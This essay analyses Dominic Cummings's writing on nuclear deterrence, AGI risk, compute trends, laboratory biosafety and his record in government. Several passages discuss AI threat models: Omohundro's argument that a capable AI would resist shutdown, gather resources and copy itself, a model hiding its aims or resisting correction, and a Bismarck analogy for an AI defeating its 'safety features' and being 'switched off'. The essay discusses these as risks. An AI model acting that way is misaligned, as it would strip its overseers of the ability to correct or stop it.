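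Payne says American strategists assumed that no rational leader would risk national destruction. Any leader who did would be irrational by definition, so the theory was a tautology. If fear of retaliation kept the peace, leaving both sides vulnerable was "stabilising" and missile defence was "destabilising". The theory also let strategists count warheads rather than study the people in the Kremlin. The economist Thomas Schelling recommended predicting others from an armchair "by asking how you would behave if you had your wits about you".

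Payne distinguishes "rational" from "reasonable". A leader is rational if he picks actions that serve his goals, and reasonable if the observer recognises those goals and finds them sensible. Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear war if the United States invaded Cuba, although Cuba would not have survived it. This was rational if he cared more about the victory of socialism than about his country's survival. Leopoldo Galtieri, the Argentine general who seized the Falklands in 1982, misjudged Britain because he could not see why a European country would fight for distant islands that served no national interest.

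Payne's most damaging evidence came from archives that opened after 1991. NATO planners imagined that a war in Europe might stay limited while the two sides bargained, but Soviet plans called for heavy nuclear and chemical strikes across Western Europe from very early on.

This seriously weakens theories about controlling a nuclear war once it has begun. It weakens the claim that fear of retaliation prevented one much less, because a state can plan to use everything it has in a war and still be desperate to avoid it. Payne's long list of surprises, from Pearl Harbor to India's nuclear tests of 1998, has a related weakness, because it includes predictions that failed but does not count threats that worked. His cases do not disprove the theory of deterrence, though Cummings is right that survival does not prove it.

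Historians have the same argument about the Cuban missile crisis. Vaughan (2022), in *Nuclear war*, describes John Lewis Gaddis's view that both leaders feared retaliation and kept it under control. Vaughan thinks luck saved them, and says most scholars now agree. The two explanations are compatible, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could both have been thoroughly deterred while a submarine captain who believed war had started prepared to fire.

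### From neglected weapons to neglected AI

In the 2022 essay, Cummings turned his inference about AI into a "Golden Rule". He argued that because leaders do not take nuclear weapons seriously, one should "never assume they're taking X seriously", or that a capable team is working on X. He insisted that he meant this literally.

The rule is a sensible starting assumption, but it only works if governments attend to the most dangerous things first, and they often attend to whatever is new. By Cummings's account, nuclear strategy became a niche subject after 1991, hidden by classification and with little political reward for anyone who studied it. AI, by contrast, has attracted political attention, and Britain did set up a capable team to test it. The rule is better at predicting what happens after the novelty wears off.

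He ended the March 2019 post by warning that without big changes "we are simply waiting for the law of averages". In his *Q&A*, which he was still updating in 2026, he writes, "A ~1% chance per year is ~100% long-term." If the risk is 1% every year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50% after 69 years, reaches about 63% after a century and passes 95% after about 300 years.

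Nobody has measured the 1% annual risk, and at 0.1% a year the chance of catastrophe over a century is under 10%. The phrase "law of averages" also wrongly suggests that a disaster becomes due after a run of luck, when next year's risk in the calculation is still 1%. The risk could also fall over time. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total chance of catastrophe would never exceed about 18%. On balance this supports Cummings's argument that institutions have to change, because it shows how much steady improvement would reduce the danger.

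When a reader called John von Neumann a monster for wanting to strike the Soviet Union first, Cummings asked the reader to imagine that one of the nuclear near misses had become a war that killed billions. He suspected that the survivors, if asked whether they wished America had removed Stalin between 1945 and 1950, before he had hydrogen bombs, would say "Obviously yes". He compared this with removing Hitler in 1936, which many people would have condemned at the time.

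Cummings's argument is flawed because it considers only the perspective of people who survived a hypothetical accidental nuclear war. A president who started a preventive war in 1948 would certainly have killed a great many people to prevent a later war that might never happen, and so far has not. Cummings went on to praise Bismarck's "extreme epistemic humility" about how history might branch, but such humility is a better argument against preventive war than for it. Although he did not say so, someone who believes that a rival's AGI could destroy everything could use the same reasoning to justify attacking the rival's laboratories first.

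### What a race would cost

Cummings wanted to know how large a "Manhattan Project for AGI" might be, and took his numbers from Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). Carey began with *AI and compute* (2018), in which the AI company OpenAI found that the amount of calculation used to train the largest AI systems, or training compute, had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. That is a tenfold increase in a little under a year. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment grew slightly more slowly than its compute, rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

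Carey started from the $10 million or so that AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment at the time, had cost. For a ceiling he took 1% of American GDP, about what the Manhattan Project cost, or $200 billion. That is 20,000 times as much, or 4.3 tenfold steps, and 4.3 steps take five to six years. (Carey made a small slip in combining the two trends. Corrected, each step takes about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the dates forward by a few months.)

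Cummings said he could not comment on the technical side but thought the spending ceiling of 1% of GDP was too low. He argued that money never constrained the Manhattan Project and that General Groves would have got more than 1% if he had needed it. A country that believed it was in an existential struggle might spend at least five to eight times that share, as America did on defence at the height of the Cold War.

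| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company (Carey) | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 |
| The US government at 1% of GDP (Carey) | $200 billion | 2023 to mid-2024 |
| The US government at 5–8% of GDP (Cummings) | $1–1.6 trillion | 2024 to late 2025 |

His correction makes little difference, because when costs rise tenfold every year or so, a ceiling eight times higher is reached only about a year later. It also compares a defence budget, which pays for a whole military, with Carey's figure for a single experiment.

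The trend ended almost immediately. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that training costs across a wider set of systems had grown about tenfold every two years between 2009 and 2022.

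Private companies, rather than a government in a panic, paid for the systems that followed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training, and a reply there adds that the largest models may have used more. 10^26 operations is roughly 600 times the 1.6 × 10^23 or so that AlphaGo Zero used. The largest experiments would have passed 10^26 in under three years if the 2018 trend had continued.

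Carey had also estimated the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, as a rough marker for AGI. His middle figure was about 6 × 10^26 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models were highly capable with less than a sixth of that. Cummings was right to worry about the technology, but computation was the wrong quantity to watch because the same amount could later achieve much more, presumably because methods improved.

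### When AGI might arrive

Cummings quoted widely differing forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and had said that human extinction would probably follow. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI as capable as a small animal within a few years and human-level AI some years or decades after that. Two physicists whom Cummings described as among the smartest people he had ever spoken to thought AGI would need dozens of ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize. They expected enthusiasm for neural networks to fade as earlier waves had, and would have bet on AGI taking 50 to 80 years.

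Cummings did not take a side. He borrowed two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the alignment problem. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he helped to achieve it, and in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Both men underestimated how close the breakthrough was, but the physicists' story of repeated disappointment shows that experts can also be too optimistic. The advice to prepare because nobody knows was still good.

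The early dates now look much more plausible than the late ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's AI has already at least doubled the pace of the company's progress. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That forecast depends heavily on the assumption of compounding, but the plateau the physicists expected has not arrived.

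### Secrecy, openness and one attempt

The post's central dilemma comes from comparing the nuclear record with the alignment problem. Cummings thought secret, centralised control had been "a disaster for nuclear weapons". He quoted a leader of the digital fabrication movement, who argued that the internet became safer because outsiders could examine and attack its protocols, and that central control creates a single point of failure. He also cited an argument from the geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt that secrecy turns science into a "blind search algorithm", because small teams cannot foresee all the consequences of their work and the people who could warn them do not know about it.

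Cummings also said he would "bet a lot" that China and Russia, at least, had hacked and spied on DeepMind and its competitors, and he advised planning on the assumption that dangerous breakthroughs would "leak almost instantly". The claim about spying is hard to disprove, since good spies leave no public trace. The planning assumption is a much stronger claim, and it conflicts with his warning elsewhere in the post that one country might gain a lead in AI that nobody could catch. If breakthroughs leak at once, such a lead would have to rest on things that spies cannot copy, such as chips, money and skilled people.

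All this favours openness. But open systems become safe through trial and error, and Yudkowsky warned that with AI smarter than its makers, "you have to get it right on the first try". In his example of an off switch, the AI must want the switch to exist, let people press it, not press it itself, and keep these attitudes if it rewrites its own program.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose paper Cummings strongly recommended, explains why this is hard. A rational system will achieve more of almost any goal by staying in operation, acquiring resources, copying itself and becoming more efficient. It will therefore tend to do these things, in harmful ways, unless its designers explicitly prevent it. Cummings noticed in 2022 that this is Payne's distinction again, and ended his nuclear essay with an AI that would be perfectly rational even as it turned all the atoms in the universe into paperclips.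 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point about the hope that people and robots will simply work as a team. He asked how anyone forms a team with a robot that does not share their objectives.

Cummings asked, "Are we snookered?!" but did not answer. The dilemma is slightly less severe than he suggested, because "openness" covers several things. A laboratory can report its accidents without publishing its models. Nuclear history supports this, since Sagan and the National Security Archive used declassified documents to expose the false alarms without revealing how to build a warhead. Cummings approved of OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of a language model, reasoning that people who find a security flaw do not publish it immediately.

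Whether alignment allows only one attempt is harder to settle. Developers can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. The answer depends on whether those lessons still apply to an AI capable enough to hide its aims or resist correction. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use the early attempts deliberately. Each company would adopt common limits on its models' measured abilities, and cross one only when it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

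### The way out he proposed

Cummings offered only a "hypothesis" about how to escape. Technical experts, political "renegades" and the public would form a "weird alliance" to surround the insiders, and three things would have to change at roughly the same time. Powerful people would need new "models for effective action", which he thought they would get only from a freak individual or group, probably in a crisis, or if someone somehow changed their incentives. The world would need a new institution with global reach and public trust, since he considered the United Nations "worse than useless" for this purpose. And voters would have to be persuaded that technology could greatly benefit them personally as well as avert disaster, so that they would pressure politicians.

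Cummings promised a separate post on a specific project that might do all this. The *Q&A* describes one candidate, a permanent lunar base with people from many countries, which would encourage humanity to think of "us against the universe". The base might improve relations between states, but it would not let them see what was happening in each other's laboratories.

A global institution would need that information. Cummings wrote, summarising Payne, that Russia and China are "quite happy to violate agreements", so trust alone would not be enough. Inspectors might count the chips in large data centres, but backslashN sees the low compute figures for recent Claude models as bad news for that plan, because a dangerous model might need fewer chips than the inspectors were looking for. A more modest arrangement existed by late 2026, though it depended on a company's continued consent. Anthropic's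 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that the company would admit outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

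## How readers reacted and what he did next

Most published reactions to the March 2019 post came after Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and made Cummings his chief adviser, so those readers were judging Cummings as a powerful adviser as well as judging the post.

### AI safety readers and the job advertisement

At the end of 2019, an annual review of AI alignment research included the post and praised its "sophisticated discussion of AGI safety". It said the post was noteworthy mainly because its author had masterminded Brexit and the recent Conservative landslide. One commenter thought this was probably the most important thing to happen that decade for effective altruists and rationalists. Effective altruism is a movement to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. The rationalists are an overlapping online community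 that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

The commenters had some reason to be excited, because Cummings had read writers from their community and had posted on one of their forums. But they welcomed a reader in high office and barely discussed his argument. The reader in his own comments section who had said that AGI was nothing like Apollo examined the post more closely.

On 2 January 2020 Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, project managers, policy experts and "assorted weirdos" to work in Downing Street. He put a quotation from Yudkowsky near the top. A member of an effective altruist forum urged others to apply so that somebody on the new team would keep Cummings's attention on AI alignment and other existential risks. The same person acknowledged that this might not work, because Cummings had written about many other subjects and day-to-day distractions are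 normal in such jobs. Another member considered emailing him some uncontroversial proposals, such as modest steps to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, but someone replied that cold emails are rarely a good idea.

Accounts differ on what the advertisement achieved. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) says its only tangible result was the hiring and rapid firing of two men with unacceptable views. A biographical note on David Lowry's blog lists several short-term appointments, including the education expert Baroness Wolf and Professor Vernon Gibson, so "only" is probably too harsh. The best-known recruit was Andrew Sabisky, a "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of predicting events. He resigned in February after newspapers found that he had proposed enforced contraception to prevent an "underclass"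 and had claimed that black Americans had lower average IQs than white Americans. Cummings had wanted unusual people whom the normal process would reject, but the episode showed that it rejects some people for good reasons.

### What the critics objected to

In *A Modern Utopian* (Dublin Review of Books, 2020), the social policy professor Bryan Fanning objects that Cummings wants experts to make decisions that belong to voters. Fanning borrows the political theorist David Runciman's distinction between technocrats, who know how to reach a goal somebody else has set, and "epistocrats", who believe that knowing more also entitles them to choose the goal. He considers Cummings an epistocrat, citing Cummings's contempt for the "chimp" politics of Westminster and his wish to replace elected ministers with chief executives picked by the prime minister.

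Fanning drew mostly on Cummings's 2013 essay on education, but his objection also applies to the AI posts. Knowledge of systems engineering does not settle how much risk a country should accept from AI or who should benefit from it, because those are choices about goals. In Cummings's defence, the March 2019 post included the public in the "weird alliance" that would force governments to act. But the public's role was to pressure politicians, and Cummings said little about what would happen if voters disagreed with the experts in the alliance.

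Fanning also notes how far Cummings had moved from the previous generation of free-market Conservatives. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered across an economy, so governments should leave markets alone. Cummings thinks that markets and technology cause violent disruptions, and that governments must try to understand and steer complex systems. On AI, his position looks stronger than Hayek's, since markets have no obvious way to price the risk of human extinction.

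The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made a more practical complaint after interviewing 17 contractors, former officials and members of Cummings's team. He had a detailed picture of how information should flow to the prime minister, it said, but neither he nor his colleagues ever spelled out what policies a data-led government would pursue. Cummings's theory also depends on recruiting exceptional people, and the Bureau found that several technical leaders and entrepreneurs had refused to work on the government's digital projects, some because they wanted no part in Brexit, which he supported. Project Maven had the same problem when Google's engineers objected to its purpose.

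### The bio-labs post

Three days after the March 2019 post, Cummings published a shorter one about laboratories that study dangerous viruses, and he explicitly linked the two. He thought that with these laboratories, as with nuclear bases, everyone assumed somebody competent was in charge.

Nearly all the evidence came from an article by Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, about experiments that make bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. According to Klotz, human error caused between 67% and 79% of the incidents that could have exposed laboratory workers, so better buildings would not solve the problem. He cited a conservative estimate of about a 20% chance that at least one of ten such laboratories would release a virus within ten years. He put the chance of a release starting a pandemic at perhaps 15%, which makes the chance of a pandemic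 3% per decade. Klotz thought American incident reports implied a release probability five to ten times higher. If that factor applies to each laboratory separately, the chance of at least one release in a decade rises to roughly 70–90%.

Cummings also proposed a "red team", a group hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. He thought such a team, with less than £1 million, no rules and a few special forces soldiers or professional criminals, could break into Britain's most secure laboratories and steal material that could kill millions. He guessed that almost no MPs understood how the laboratories were protected.

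On 25 May 2020, while defending his trips during the first lockdown, Cummings told reporters that he had written in 2019 about "the possible threat of coronaviruses" and an "urgent need for planning". Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* compared archived copies and found that his blog had not mentioned coronaviruses until April, when he added another passage from Klotz's article. The passage was about two researchers in China who caught SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, from badly inactivated samples in 2004. The Independent's *Coronavirus* puts the addition at a little over 100 words. The site's records date the edit to 8.55 p.m. on 14 April, according to Manavis (2020), in *Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses*.

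Downing Street confirmed the edit. An unnamed source there pointed out that the original post had linked to Klotz's article, which discussed the SARS case. That does not support the claim, because linking to an article is not the same as writing about what it mentions. "Urgent need for planning" was also an exaggeration. The post called for tighter laboratory security and better institutions, which might prevent an outbreak, but it did not discuss how Britain should prepare for one.

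Without the edit, Cummings would have had a decent record to point to. A year before the pandemic, when few people in politics were interested, he had warned that one could kill on a vast scale. The misleading version persisted anyway. When Cummings gave evidence to the Commons health and science committees on 26 May 2021, the chair, Greg Clark, credited his blog with warning that viruses from Asian laboratories posed "a real danger of a worldwide pandemic". Klotz had written those words about bird flu research.

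### The red team he did not send

At the same hearing, Cummings described a text exchange that was more damaging than the edit. On 25 January 2020 he had asked Matt Hancock, the health secretary, how well Britain had prepared for something like Ebola or a flu pandemic. Hancock replied that there were "full plans up to and including pandemic levels" and that they were regularly refreshed. Cummings wrote back "Great", said that what he was reading about flu preparations was very worrying, and did not pursue the matter.

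He said he was running red teams on "lots of other things in Government" at the time, but not on this. He believed that one Saturday spent reviewing the plans with outside experts would have shown that they were hollow. Instead, Downing Street found out at the end of February. He apologised for this and for not having hit "the panic button" much sooner.

The Saturday is a guess made with hindsight, and outside experts might have been reassured too, since Cummings says the World Health Organization had reassured him. Clark pointed out, however, that the organisation declared an international emergency on 30 January. Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with the March 2019 post's thesis that governments fail because the people in charge do not know the right methods. Cummings, who worked outside the prime minister's door, knew the method and had recommended it in writing for almost this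 exact danger, but he was too busy with a rail project, a reshuffle and procurement to use it.

### Data, defence and ARIA

Cummings's plan for Downing Street was a scaled-down version of what he had blogged about. A new unit would monitor departments in real time, show the prime minister which ones were underperforming, and shape policy accordingly. He is also said to have wanted to abolish permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head departments, and to cut the cabinet from 22 members to six or seven. In December 2019 Ben Warner, a physicist who had worked on the Leave campaign, became a special adviser and began planning to link the government's separate records on households, including income, education, health and crime.

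Cummings had always said reform would need an emergency, and the pandemic was one. On 12 March he met 22 technology companies. But according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the government soon fell back on management consultants. Over the summer, call centres failed to reach about a fifth of the people who had tested positive. In October the tracing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it relied on Excel spreadsheets, a problem Downing Street had been warned about months earlier. When Johnson asked for live data on hospital performance, the head of the NHS resisted and Downing Street got a simplified version.

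A week after Cummings left, the Bureau concluded, slightly prematurely, that his plans "had come to naught". In a 2024 conversation published by City Journal, he said that the data science team he began in January 2020 had sat 30 metres from the prime minister, that governments elsewhere had copied it, and that Keir Starmer signed papers to dismantle it on his first day in office. This is his account alone, and he has good reason to exaggerate both the team's importance and how it ended. If it is even roughly right, the team lasted more than three and a half years after he left.

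Procurement reform stopped soon after it started. Cummings told MPs that he spent much of January and early February 2020 on it, holding weekly meetings in the Cabinet Room. He then cancelled the meetings because the government could not buy what it needed for the pandemic. He also visited secret sites and found special forces going without equipment that cost thousands of pounds while the Ministry of Defence wasted billions. Days after he left, Johnson announced an extra £16.5 billion for the armed forces over four years, including funding for a new AI centre. It is unclear how much Cummings influenced this decision, and he had argued that the ministry spent its money badly rather than that it had too little.

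His clearest success was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA, which he had made a condition of joining Johnson's government. Its model was ARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the early internet. Parliament passed the law creating ARIA in 2022, more than a year after Cummings left, and the government gave it an initial £800 million. The agency can back risky projects without following the usual procurement rules. It closely matches his 2019 recommendation for a new organisation with unusual freedom to choose its people and projects. ARIA later committed £59 million to research on mathematical safety guarantees for AI.

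ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information requests. Supporters argued that a small agency should not spend its time answering them. But Cummings had approvingly cited the argument that secrecy turns science into a "blind search algorithm", and that argument seems to apply well to an agency that funds AI safety research. ARIA can still publish its results voluntarily. Nobody can yet say whether its approach works, because such research can take decades to prove useful.

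### Three hours on nuclear weapons

In autumn 2020 Cummings tried to get Johnson to study Britain's nuclear weapons. According to his 2022 essay on deterrence, Cummings wanted a weekend at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, with outside specialists. Johnson resisted, and Cummings "forced" him to set aside three hours. Officials described decaying infrastructure and bills of "many tens of billions" of pounds, which Cummings blamed on 25 years of neglect and bad procurement under both parties. Johnson "sort of" listened. After collecting the phone he had left outside for security, he angrily told Cummings, "What a waste of my time."

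Cummings is the only source for that remark. He published it in the early weeks of the war in Ukraine, in an essay that called for "regime change" in London, so he was not a neutral witness. Because the details were classified, he also refused to discuss them with journalists. Prospect's *Is the UK capable of maintaining its nuclear arsenal?* (2022) describes his point about deteriorating infrastructure as worth hearing, whatever one thinks of him, but does not confirm what happened in the meeting.

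If the story is accurate, it supports Cummings's claim that leaders neglect the subject, though a prime minister dealing with a second wave of infections had a better excuse than most. It also casts doubt on his idea that a few well-placed people can change a government. He was probably the most powerful adviser in the country and cared about nuclear safety more than almost anyone in politics, yet he got only three hours. According to Cummings, able officials below the top had pleaded with him to help end years of neglect. They still lacked a prime minister who cared, although Cummings had helped Johnson win his majority.

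### The talks with Sunak

Cummings tried again with Rishi Sunak, who had said as a candidate in 2022 that Cummings would have "absolutely nothing to do with" his government. They met that December and spoke again in July 2023. Cummings says he offered to help defeat Labour if Sunak would act on his priorities, which included nuclear infrastructure, defence procurement, pandemics, AI and the machinery of government. According to BBC's *Dominic Cummings*, he says Sunak wanted him to work secretly on political strategy and promised that he could return to Downing Street after the election. Cummings declined. Downing Street said that the two had a broad discussion about politics and campaigning and that no job was offered.

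The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because a promise of a role after an election is not quite a job offer. Cummings wrote that Sunak feared involving him openly would "drive the MPs and media mad". That fear was reasonable given Cummings's reputation.

Between the two conversations, Sunak's government set up the AI taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Sunak had turned Cummings down, but he took substantial action on that one item without him.

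### AI from 2023 to 2026

In 2019 Cummings thought governments were unfit to handle AGI but might be reformed in time, and he took no side on when it would arrive. By November 2024 he was more pessimistic about governments, telling the physicist Shivaji Sondhi in a conversation published by City Journal that it was "practically impossible to imagine them coping with AI". He compared AI with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, the subject of his bio-labs post. Those experiments are fairly simple to regulate, he argued, because experts can weigh the benefits against the risks, whereas the people building AI disagree about what the risks are. Yet governments had failed to regulate the experiments even after a pandemic.

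He still cited General Groves, but he now put more weight on talent than on forgotten methods. He said people like Groves no longer work for the state because they are building companies such as SpaceX and Stripe. This is a better explanation than the one he gave in 2019, because it accounts for why the methods could be taught in every engineering school and still do so little for governments. It also implies a harder problem, since a prime minister can learn the methods from Groves's memoir more easily than he can compete with SpaceX for staff.

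Cummings's clearest new position was his rejection of Leopold Aschenbrenner's strategy for dealing with China. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should race to superintelligence, gain a lead of perhaps two years, and then negotiate from strength. Cummings thought this would never work because China "would take extreme measures to stop it" if Washington announced that it was about to make every existing weapon irrelevant. He added that leaders in a nuclear crisis might have 20 minutes to decide, without knowing whether the other side still controlled its AI systems.

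In 2019 Cummings considered the case for removing Stalin before the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs. Five years later he described how that reasoning looks to the country that has fallen behind, and used it to argue against an AI race. His argument is weaker because he offered no way to stop the race. If the United States slows down and China does not, Washington will have the same reason to fear being behind.

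Over the next two years he wrote more about political breakdown. In a 2025 profile quoted by LinkMachineGo's *the latest from dominic cummings bunker* (2025), he compared the present with the 1840s, when new technology and new ideologies upset governments across Europe, and said that AI and biological engineering were about to "smash into all our lives". He also predicted civil war in Britain. Merrick (2025), in *The rage of Dominic Cummings*, asked whether Cummings was cheering it on.

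He also began using AI models seriously. *#1 AI models, power, politics, and performance* (Cummings, 2026), from April 2026, describes ten experiments built around his 400-page chronology of Bismarck's career. He had the models check its facts, look for signs of conspiracy, and apply Bismarck's diplomacy to Ukraine and Taiwan. He concluded that a paid model is more useful for political research than about 99% of MPs. It was sensible to choose a subject he had studied for decades, because he could catch the models' mistakes. But he graded the results himself, and no MPs took the same test for comparison.

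In one experiment he asked the models to treat Bismarck as an analogy for an AI that people are trying to control. Bismarck always chose moves that kept his own options open and closed off his opponents', as a good chess program does. Cummings says that the political "safety features" meant to restrain him failed, including attempts to "switch him off". The analogy resembles Steve Omohundro's argument, which Cummings had recommended in 2019, about why a capable AI would resist being stopped. It also offers some hope, since Kaiser Wilhelm II did dismiss Bismarck in 1890, though only after nearly 28 years.

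By then Cummings had given up most of his interest in Westminster, although he was still writing in May 2026 about recruiting talent for a "new regime" in Britain. He visited the San Francisco Bay Area to talk to people in the AI laboratories and published his notes on 30 October. He was no longer neutral about timing. Weeks earlier OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, many of them important and long unsolved, and he was furious that the main British and American newspapers had ignored them.

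In his notes *AI and power*, Cummings (2026) calls his views "highly incoherent" and says he sympathises with people who are very hostile to each other. He expects AI to cause more destruction than the optimists think, and expects that attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate it will probably do more harm than good. He hopes AI will speed up the replacement of those regimes, because he believes they are leading their countries towards violence and war. In 2019 he wanted voters to push politicians to act, and he wanted a new global institution to oversee the technology. His distrust of existing governments has since grown so strong that he would rather they mostly kept out of it.

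Governments have earned some of that distrust, but Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence that an old regime can do something useful about AI. A bigger problem is that new regimes take years to build, and Cummings wrote in the same notes that AI had already automated "the generation of better-than-human ideas" in mathematics, physics and computer science. If he is right about that, the governments he wants to replace will still be in charge during the period he thinks most dangerous.
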